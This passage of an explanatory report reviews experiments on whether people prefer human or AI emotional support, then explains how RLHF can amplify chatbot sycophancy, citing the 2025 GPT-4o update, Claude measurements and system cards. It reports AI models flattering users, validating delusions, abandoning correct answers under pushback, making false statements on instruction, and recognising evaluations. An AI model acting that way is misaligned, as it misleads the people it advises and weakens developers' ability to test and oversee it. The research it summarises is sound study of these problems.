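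Fear of being judged was low in both groups, at less than 2 out of 5. People describing everyday annoyances to a stranger online did not worry much about judgment, so a chatbot could do little to reduce that fear. The effect might be larger for someone with more to hide, but these experiments did not test that.

The remaining three experiments concerned empathy. In the fourth and fifth, everyone talked to the same chatbot, and those who knew it was an AI were more likely to find it more empathetic than expected. In the fifth, they also thought this kind of support was more effective. The sixth used real human supporters, and the advantage in perceived effectiveness was no longer significant. An indirect effect through surpassed expectations remained, but its 95% confidence interval (0.002 to 0.31) only just excluded zero.

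The fifth experiment, the only one the researchers did not preregister, also tested two other reasons for rating AI support highly. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI felt freer to express negative emotions (d = 0.39) and were more confident that it could help them with future problems (d = 0.52). When Raveendhran and Foulk analysed all three reasons together, confidence in future help had the largest indirect effect. Convenience may partly explain this, because people can expect to reach a chatbot again but not the same hotline worker.

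People who felt freer to express negative emotions did not visibly express more of them. In each of the four experiments with live conversations, the researchers counted words for negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness, and found no significant difference between messages to an AI and messages to a real or supposed human. Word counts are a crude measure, since "I was upset" counts the same whether it introduces a trivial complaint or a secret, but the results agree with the later research on disclosure.

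People may also stop being surprised by AI's empathy. Raveendhran and Foulk collected these data between 2021 and early 2025, and they think people will revise their expectations as they gain experience. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT every week for a year already knows that it will sound sympathetic. The surprise may help explain why a first conversation goes well, but it explains less well why people keep coming back.

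All six experiments assigned people to a supporter, so they show how people respond to human or AI support but not which they would choose. When experiments offer a choice, people often prefer comfort from a human.

### Whether people are right to expect judgment

None of these experiments tested whether a human listener would have judged anyone. Raveendhran and Foulk connect their work to research on "undersociality", the tendency to avoid contact because of needlessly pessimistic expectations. People who need support underestimate how willing and helpful others will be, and people who could offer it underestimate how well others will receive it. The woman and her friend, who has heard about the promotion, may therefore each hesitate to ring the other.

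In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger on the train and others to sit alone. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey. Other commuters had predicted the opposite, partly because they underestimated how interested strangers would be in talking.

People make a similar error about conversations that are more personal, and socially riskier, than small talk on a train. In *Overly Shallow?* (2022), Michael Kardas, Amit Kumar and Epley paired strangers to discuss intimate questions, such as when they had last cried in front of someone. Participants felt less awkward and more connected than they had expected, and they had underestimated how much a stranger would care about what they revealed.

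The error can also persist after a conversation. In *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (2018), Erica Boothby and colleagues asked people who had just met how much they liked each other and how much they thought the other person liked them. On average, people were better liked than they believed. Among first-year students who shared accommodation, this "liking gap" lasted several months.

Based on this research, some people who turn to a chatbot to avoid judgment would probably not have been judged. But the research does not show that the fear is usually wrong. The participants were mostly strangers in pleasant settings, and people who overestimate awkwardness do not necessarily overestimate the chance that a friend will criticise them or gossip. Average results are also a poor guide to how a particular listener will react. The person in a rural, religious area who was wondering whether they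 were non-binary may have been right about their neighbours.

### Who seeks company after a rejection

Maner, DeWall and colleagues (2007), in *Does Social Exclusion Motivate Interpersonal Reconnection?*, found that rejection often makes people more interested in connecting with others rather than more cautious about them. They asked 56 students to write about a time they had been rejected, a time they had been accepted, or what they had done the previous day. The researchers then described a proposed campus service for making friends. Interest in the service averaged 7.82 on a twelve-point scale among students who had recalled a rejection, 6.07 among those who had recalled acceptance and 5.10 among those who had written about the previous day.

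In a second experiment, students took a personality test and some received a false prediction that they would end up alone. This group was keener to work with other people on the next task than students who heard that they would have good relationships. The group was also keener than students who heard that they would have many accidents, so bad news alone does not explain the result.

Later experiments measured fear of negative evaluation. In one, 49 students exchanged video messages with a partner. Some then heard that the partner had to leave early, while others heard that the partner had seen their video and did not want to meet them. Each student then judged a drawing, supposedly by that partner or by someone new, and could award the artist up to $5.

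Among students with little fear of negative evaluation, those who had been rejected gave a new partner about $1.24 more than those who had not. Rejection did not make students with a lot of fear more generous, and may have made them less so. Both groups gave less to a partner who had rejected them. In another experiment, rejected students gave more to a new partner only when they expected to meet that person, which suggests they were hoping for company and not just feeling kind.

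The difference between fearful and less fearful students is plausible but uncertain. It appeared in three experiments, but each had only 34 to 53 participants. In the last experiment, the full statistical test for the difference was not significant (p = 0.12), and the difference appeared only when the researchers looked separately at students who expected a meeting.

If this holds, some people should respond to rejection by seeking out other people, and some by looking for somewhere safer. Maner and colleagues did not offer their students a chatbot, so they could not show that the fearful ones would have used one. De Gennaro and colleagues suggest that supportive chatbots could especially attract people with social anxiety or chronic loneliness. Surveys of social anxiety can test this idea more directly.

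### An invented example of the choice

A simple calculation shows how an exaggerated fear could lead someone to choose a chatbot. The example and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the woman who missed the promotion is deciding whether to ring a friend or open ChatGPT. Let p be the chance that the friend responds badly, B the benefit of a good response, C the cost of a bad one and e the effort of calling. On average, confiding in the friend is worth

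(1 − p)B − pC − e.

Let B = 10, C = 12 and e = 1, and let the chatbot be worth 4. If she believes her friend is 40% likely to respond badly, the call is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 12) − 1 = 0.2, so she opens ChatGPT. If the true chance is 10%, the call is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 12) − 1 = 6.8, and calling would have been better. The two options are worth the same when p is about 23%.

She chooses the chatbot because she overestimates how often a conversation with her friend will go badly. Given that belief, her choice is reasonable. It does not depend on affirmation, since the chatbot's 4 points could come entirely from a quick, attentive reply. She can still prefer a good conversation with her friend, which is worth 9 points after subtracting the effort of calling.

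Correcting the mistake would not always change the decision. At two in the morning, the effort of waking a friend might be 5 instead of 1. The call would then be worth 2.8 even at the true 10% risk, and the chatbot would be the better choice simply because it is more convenient. C, the harm from a bad response, might also be far more than 12 if someone could lose their home because the secret got out. With effort back at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the chatbot is the better choice at a 10% risk whenever C is above 40.

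She may also underestimate the chatbot. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people often received more empathy from AI than they expected, so a conversation she expects to be worth 4 might be worth 5 or 6. At the true risk, it would have to be worth more than 6.8 to be a better choice than calling her friend.

If she spends the evening with ChatGPT, she also doesn't learn how her friend would have reacted. She may keep believing that the risk is 40% and make the same choice after the next disappointment. If she rang, there would be a 90% chance of a good response, which might lower her estimate. Users who rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then have it with a person do learn how that person reacts. But de Gennaro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with an unmet need for company became less willing to seek contact with others after talking to a virtual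 character. This happened only when the character behaved empathetically.

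## Whether people choose a person or an AI for comfort

Someone who feels less judged by a machine may still prefer to hear from a person. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) repeatedly let participants choose between the two.

### Two decks of cards

In their first experiment, 152 adults from an online research platform saw two decks of cards, one labelled "HUMAN" and the other "AI". Each of the 20 trials had five steps:

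1. The participant read about a painful event and imagined living through it. In one, they went to tell their father how much they cared about him and learned that he had died in his sleep.
2. They wrote three words describing how they felt.
3. They picked a deck.
4. They read a caring reply from the source they had picked. The labels were honest: student research assistants had written the human replies in advance, and GPT-4o had written the AI ones.
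5. They rated the reply on a seven-point scale, for example on how compassionate it was and how comforted they felt.

The second experiment repeated this with students. The third used better human replies, some written by crisis responders and some by members of the public whose writing had scored highly for empathy. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, knowing they would later receive real replies to two of them.

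| Experiment | People | Who wrote the human replies | Trials in which people chose a human | How much higher they rated AI replies (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3 | 195 students | Crisis responders and selected writers | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |
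| 4 | 148 adults | Other online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 for both |

People preferred humans to AI in all four experiments, but only mildly. In the second, participants chose the human deck over the AI deck in an average of between 11 and 12 trials out of 20.

The experiments also provide limited evidence about individual preferences. In the second, 69% of students chose humans in most trials, 16% chose AI in most, and 14% split their choices evenly. If every student had simply had a 57.8% chance of picking the human deck each time, we would expect about 68%, 18% and 14%. The results are so close to this that they give almost no sign of a separate group of students who like AI comfort. People differed more in the experiment where they wrote about their own lives. About 26% chose AI most of the time, compared with the 20% we would expect if everyone had had the same 58.4% chance of picking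 the human.

### Why choices and ratings diverge

Wenger and colleagues call this combination of results the "AI empathy choice paradox". It may arise partly because participants rated only the replies they had chosen. Someone who picks AI when they want only a clear, well-worded message, and a human when they want more, could easily be happier with the AI replies. The ratings do not show what participants would have thought of the replies they turned down.

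In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text chat, and told them which they would be talking to. The analysis covered 944 people.

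Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated its empathy 0.72 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who got a human rated the human's, and their satisfaction was 1.22 points higher. People who had wanted a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who got a human, but they did not rate their listener's empathy significantly higher. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had asked for an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received the messages. High average ratings for AI comfort may therefore be a poor guide to how someone who wants a person would respond to it.

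The quality of the human replies matters too. Wenger and colleagues' rating gap shrank from more than 0.8 points to about 0.2 when better writers supplied the human replies, and people also chose humans most often in that experiment. In the live chats, the human listeners were strangers doing a paid task, and they averaged 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. Many people have a friend who would do better than these listeners.

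Participants in the card experiments thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, even though writing a sympathetic paragraph takes a chatbot no effort. They may have been judging effort by the length and polish of the text. In the first experiment, people who saw more effort in the human replies tended to choose humans more often. This fits the idea that people value human sympathy partly because someone has taken trouble over it, and that a perfunctory reply loses much of that value.

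### The same words from a human and from an AI

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, removed differences in writing quality by having an AI write every reply. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, they told people that the replies came from either a human or an AI. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt more positive and less negative emotion after reading them. They rated these replies lower if they suspected that the human had used AI to help write them.

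Dora Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated one of these experiments. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote a reply, and then read a reply that an AI had written in both cases. They rated it as slightly less empathic when it was labeled as an AI's. The effect was d = 0.34 in the original study and d = 0.47 in Zhao's, which used a different language model and had 272 participants. Average ratings were above 8 out of 10 in both groups.

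The size of the gap depended on the kind of empathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels), affective empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (caring about the person and wanting to help). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that emphasised understanding did almost equally well whether people thought a human or an AI had written them, while replies that emphasised sharing or caring did better when people thought the writer was human. Zhao's results had the same pattern.

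The finding about caring is less secure. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate written relationship advice and found that labeling it as human-written slightly raised ratings of affective empathy (d = 0.21) but not of motivational empathy. The participants had not confided anything themselves, so whether the writer cared may have mattered less to them.

These results help explain the paradox. "I understand why you're disappointed" is useful to the woman who missed the promotion whoever writes it, because she can check it against what she feels, but "I'm so sad for you" only matters if the sender is sad. An AI can therefore write the better message without giving her what she wanted from the sender. Better wording can also outweigh the lower ratings that come with an AI label. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo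 de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written each reply.

The preference for a human label can be reconciled with Raveendhran and Foulk's finding that participants were more impressed by a chatbot's empathy when they knew it was an AI. Someone can be pleasantly surprised by an AI and still find a human's reply more empathetic. Those participants also rated AI support as more effective, which is harder to explain. Perhaps this is because they were comparing it with support from a hotline worker, who is paid to be sympathetic, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants thought another participant had written to them.

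### Waiting for a human reply

Rubin and colleagues also tested how long people would wait for a human. Participants chose between an immediate AI reply and a human reply after a wait of varying length. In another version, the human would read their account but not reply. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier paper from the project, reports that some participants would wait up to two years in either version. The magazine Nautilus, covering a talk by Rubin's co-author Anat Perry, reports that 40% were willing to wait that long for a reply.

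Convenience was therefore not the deciding factor for everyone, and neither was affirmation. Some people went without a sympathetic reply so that a human would read what they had written, because they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more.

But if 40% would wait, the other 60% took the chatbot's reply, which fits poorly with the published abstract's claim that people "consistently chose human interaction over AI" when seeking emotional engagement. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious about it, and some wanted to avoid being judged, according to ScienceBlog's *People Prefer Human Empathy Over AI, Even When Identical*.

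The length of the wait also barely affected people's choices. If they were weighing comfort against delay, fewer should have chosen a human as the delay grew, because hardly anyone who is upset tonight will still need consoling in two years. Perhaps any delay put off the people who wanted speed, while the rest were expressing a principle about human contact. Waiting also required little sacrifice, since the woman who missed the promotion could choose the human reply in such an experiment and still open ChatGPT the same evening.

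### What happens when the human is a stranger

An AI can remove social risk only when confiding in a person would carry some. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, an account of the card experiments for general readers, opens with an academic who has praised a paper to colleagues and turns to ChatGPT when it is rejected, because telling them would be embarrassing. None of the four experiments offered a choice like that. In the first three, the humans had written their replies before the participant arrived and would never learn anything about the participant. In the fourth, a stranger read one account of a real experience that the participant had already written for the researchers, so choosing an AI would have kept it from only one more reader.

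Shi and colleagues let people choose between talking live with a stranger and talking with an AI. Most chose the AI in all three experiments (75.5%, 69.6% and 63.2%). On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive (d = 0.43) but also more judgmental (d = 0.71), and both expectations predicted their choices. Those who chose the AI expected far less judgment from it than from a human (d = 1.17) and only very slightly less support. Those who chose a human expected equal judgment from both but much more support from the human (d = 1.40).

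In the first of these experiments, people stated their expectations after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choice. In the other two, people stated their expectations first, and the pattern was the same. Expected support predicted the choice slightly better than expected judgment did, so fear of judgment alone does not explain who chose the AI.

The table compares the human options people were given. The last row comes from the 28-day ChatGPT experiment, in which people said at the start whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues.

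| Experiment | The human on offer | What the human would learn | Choices of a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, 1 to 3 | A stranger who has already written the reply | Nothing | 57.1% to 62.1% of trials |
| Wenger and colleagues, 4 | A stranger who will write a reply | One written account | 58.4% of trials |
| Rubin and colleagues, with a wait of up to two years | A stranger who will write a reply | One written account | 40% of people |
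| Shi and colleagues, 1 to 3 | A stranger in a live chat | Whatever comes up in the conversation | 24.5% to 36.8% of people |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day experiment | Anyone, online or in person | Whatever the person decides to tell them | 82.1% of people (25.4% chose AI; people could choose both) |

A much smaller share of people chose a human for a live conversation than for a prepared reply. Shi and colleagues suggest that a conversation makes people more aware of the other person's judgment. That supports the claim about social risk, though the experiments also differed in their participants and questions. People may think of human warmth more readily when asked "Who would you like an empathetic response from?" than when asked "Who would you prefer to talk to?"

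The last row complicates this account. Most people chose a human once the question no longer specified a stranger, even though a friend can judge, gossip and remember. In the earlier calculation, a friend raises both the benefit of a good response (B) and the cost of a bad one (C). A stranger in a live chat may have both disadvantages, since they can still disapprove but know nothing about the person's life.

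People also seem to overestimate how judgmental a stranger will be. After chatting with one, participants rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale than they had expected. They were also less likely to say they would choose an AI next time (45.5%) than participants who had chatted with an AI (70.1%).

These volunteers may have had little to hide. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, most of them in treatment. Among those who used AI for support instead of a human, 53.0% said they worried about being judged or misunderstood, while 30.7% said they could not afford professional help and 29.2% cited delays in getting it. The survey listed more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which could have inflated the difference. Still, many of these people had access to care and avoided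 confiding in people who could act on what they heard, for example by having them hospitalised against their will.

### An experiment that would separate the two readings

People's choices so far could be explained in two ways. People may generally want comfort from humans and use AI as a substitute, or they may want it from humans only when confiding in them is safe. Shi and colleagues call for experiments that offer friends, relatives or therapists as the alternative to AI. Such experiments would be more realistic, but their results would be hard to interpret because replacing a stranger with a friend changes both the benefit and the risk of confiding.

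A better test would keep the same human listener and change only the risk of confiding in them. Researchers could randomly assign students to write about a recent sad or embarrassing experience, half to each. Everyone would then choose between an AI and a trained student listener, both available immediately. Beforehand, half would learn that the listener would never know who they were, and the other half that they would be in a seminar with the listener the following week.

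If social risk drives people to AI, more of them should choose it when they expect to meet the listener, especially if the experience is embarrassing or they strongly fear negative evaluation. For example, the share choosing AI might rise from 40% to 60% for embarrassing experiences and stay near 40% for sad ones. If people simply want human company, expecting to meet the listener should make no difference or make them more likely to choose the human, much as Wenger and colleagues' participants chose humans when nothing was at stake.

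## Why chatbots agree with their users: GPT-4o and Claude

Chatbots take their users' side partly because people reward them for it during training. Developers build a chatbot in roughly five steps:

1. They train a base model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text.
2. They fine-tune it on examples of good replies, which come from people or from existing models.
3. They ask people to compare or rate replies to the same message.
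4. They train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments and give any reply a score.
5. They have the chatbot write many replies and adjust it so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Researchers call step 2 supervised fine-tuning and steps 3 to 5 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. This training can teach a chatbot to agree with users even if nobody asks for agreement. Suppose the woman who missed the promotion asks ChatGPT whether her manager was biased. It could say yes, or it could say that it can't tell from her account alone. If raters have shown even a slight preference for replies that blame the other person, the reward model will score those replies higher, and the chatbot will learn to write more of them.

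### How training can magnify a mild preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of people preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 60% of raters prefer the reply that blames the manager, its score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. In an idealised version of step 5, training multiplies the odds of that reply by e^(0.405β), which equals 1.5^β. β measures how strongly the developer favours high scores over keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

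Suppose the chatbot blamed the manager 30% of the time before this training and gave the franker reply otherwise. The table shows how often it would blame him afterwards. All the numbers are invented.

| Training pressure (β) | If 60% of raters prefer blame | If 60% prefer the franker reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | Under 1% |

A 60% preference for agreement can therefore produce a chatbot that sides with her almost every time, so how much a chatbot agrees is a poor guide to how much people want agreement. If raters mildly preferred frankness, the same training would nearly eliminate the agreement.

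Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

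They suggest that raters might favour agreement because it can seem more supportive and because the raters may share the user's mistaken belief. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate replies to their own messages. The woman, for example, has a stake in the promotion that a hired rater lacks.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of replies that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example, a penalty of 0.405 would return the chatbot's rate of agreement to 30%. But the developer would need a program that reliably recognises unwarranted agreement, which is hard to detect when the user only hints at a view or the reply half endorses it.

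### What researchers have found since 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They gave more positive feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution when users said they liked it. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

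The researchers also had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. It labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or empathetic, and the researchers estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

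Sharma and colleagues then tested how the reward model for Claude 2 scored replies to people who believed something false. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Some of the model's apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for fuller and more convincing replies.

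Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning with that reward model, but choosing the highest-scoring of several replies reduced other forms. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so human ratings could not have been the only cause.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the other causes by testing 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. In some tests, the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model leaned towards the claimed answer, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. That kind of deference comes from step 1, before anyone has rated a reply.

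Models mostly began giving in to objections after the base-model stage of training. When a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers. Most finished assistants gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage. Perhaps the example replies in step 2 often give in politely, and models learn to do the same. Yao and colleagues could not tell which part of the training was responsible. Their main tests used fairly small models and questions with a correct answer, so the results may not extend to social sycophancy.

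### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the updated model uncritically praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

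OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that statement "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, which explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

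When users give a thumbs-up, they are judging replies to their own messages, and this is where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias. A user whose chatbot has just told her that her manager was unfair may give a thumbs-up because the reply was useful or because it pleased her, and the rating does not show which.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. This is only weak evidence that people find affirmation attractive, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI's account gives no figures for how much users preferred it.

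The complaints after the release suggest that people can like an agreeable reply and still dislike a chatbot that agrees with everything. Someone comparing two replies about a business idea may choose the more enthusiastic one, but may stop believing the praise after a week of hearing that every idea is brilliant. OpenAI made a similar point when it said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

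OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to let problems with a model's personality block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities.

### What users missed when GPT-4o disappeared

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers regained access to the model.

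On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that it did, although other companies and developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

Users might have missed GPT-4o's agreement, its warmth or its familiar character. OpenAI's January notice points most directly to warmth, since it says some subscribers preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It also says they needed more time to move some work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) instead describes people who had become attached to a model with a people-pleasing style.

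OpenAI had withdrawn the April update well before the August protests, so users were not asking for that extreme flattery back, though they may have liked the milder agreement that remained. OpenAI also has a reason to describe what users missed as warmth, since it had publicly apologised for sycophancy a few months earlier.

A reply can be warm without agreeing. A kind but frank successor to GPT-4o should satisfy users if they mainly missed its warmth, but not if they missed having their views endorsed. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users choose a friendly style or adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. These controls separate warmth from agreement only if making a model warmer does not also make it agree more. Later experiments examine whether training for warmth has this effect.

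Familiarity would produce a different pattern, because people who miss a particular character may object to any replacement at first, however warm or agreeable. Someone who has confided in GPT-4o every evening for months knows its jokes and turns of phrase, and a new model can sound unfamiliar even if it has access to the facts of her life. Users who moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to adapt again, because OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026.

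By January 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. This is consistent with most people being satisfied with the newer models, or at least getting used to them, but the figure leaves out people without a subscription who would have chosen GPT-4o. The protests show that a minority cared a great deal about the model, but not that they cared because it agreed with them.

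### How often Claude is sycophantic in personal conversations

Anthropic also measured sycophancy in its study of personal guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the nearly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

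| Conversations seeking personal guidance | Share in which Claude was sycophantic |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

In conversations about relationships, Claude often agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In conversations about other topics, the rate of sycophancy was only about 7%.

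Anthropic attributes the high rate for relationships partly to users pushing back more often, in 21% of these conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Based on the company's own figures, this seems to explain very little. If the rate were always 18% with pushback and 9% without, the extra pushback would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point, while the actual difference is about 18 points. One-sided accounts probably matter more, since Claude never hears from the partner.

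The doubled rate under pushback could also come partly from the grading. Claude can back down only when someone challenges it, so the grader had an additional way to find sycophancy in these conversations. Pushback does not always mean that a user wants agreement. The woman might object because Claude has misunderstood who made the promotion decision, and then it should change its answer.

Even in conversations about relationships, the grader found no sycophancy in three out of four, so these rates don't fit the idea that a chatbot nearly always takes the user's side without good reason. But they don't count appropriate affirmation. The next section describes a study of 11 models that measured affirmation more directly by comparing chatbots' replies with people's.

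The results also depend on the grader's idea of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises research in this area for not testing whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share, but this does not show how the users saw the replies. A user might see kindness in a reply that the grader marked as excessive praise, or flattery in one that the grader did not mark.

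### Retraining Claude to hold its position

Anthropic used its findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified ways users had pushed back that led to sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built invented relationship conversations around them. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

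This resembles steps 3 to 5, with an AI in place of the human raters. Users' immediate pleasure at hearing that they are right no longer directly affects the grade. The AI grader could still favour agreement to some extent, because its own training was similar.

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic and users had sent feedback. It gave each new model part of a conversation and presented the earlier replies as the model's own, which made changing course harder. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The rate also fell in other areas of personal guidance.

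In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages themselves were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The rate halved on deliberately difficult tests, so the 25% rate in ordinary conversations about relationships did not necessarily fall to 12.5%. The new conversations may not explain the whole drop, because Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models and did not train a version of Opus 4.7 without those conversations for comparison. The tests may also have favoured the newer model if some of the test conversations came from Opus 4.6, because those were ones in which Opus 4.6 was already known to have gone wrong.

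### Results from models released later in 2026

Later models have improved further on at least some measures. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports its pre-release tests, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer can reduce unwarranted agreement by making a model better at judging when to disagree, or by making it more negative in general. The second approach would also make Claude a worse listener for someone who has just missed a promotion.

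Progress on other kinds of honesty has been less steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When the harm seemed low, it more often followed system prompt instructions to make false statements. This could matter for companionship because a company building a companion app on such a model writes the system prompt, and might instruct the character to reassure users whatever they say.

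OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of how the model handles mental-health conversations with simulated users and whether it misleads people about its coding or a broken search tool. These tests cover related risks, but a model could do well on all of them and still tell the woman that her manager was biased.

Developers' tests are also becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an internal analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behavioural tests, the analysis linked a choice the model made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The figure for Claude Opus 5, released in July, was 32%. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changes the model's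 behaviour, or in which direction. For example, a model might disagree with a simulated user more readily than with a real one. Measuring sycophancy in ordinary conversations, as Anthropic did in the spring, largely avoids this problem.

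## Experiments on affirming advice about personal conflicts

Researchers studied flattery from computers decades before anyone measured sycophancy in chatbots. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a shared task. Some received sincere praise, some received flattery and the rest got generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew the compliments had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt better, believed they had performed better and thought more highly of the computer than the generic feedback group did. Their answers resembled those of people who had received sincere praise.

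The experiment was small, with about 14 people per group, and the compliments were only about the participant's own work. Advice about a quarrel is different because taking the user's side often means blaming someone else. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots take the user's side and tested how this affects people who ask for advice.

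### How the researchers counted affirmation

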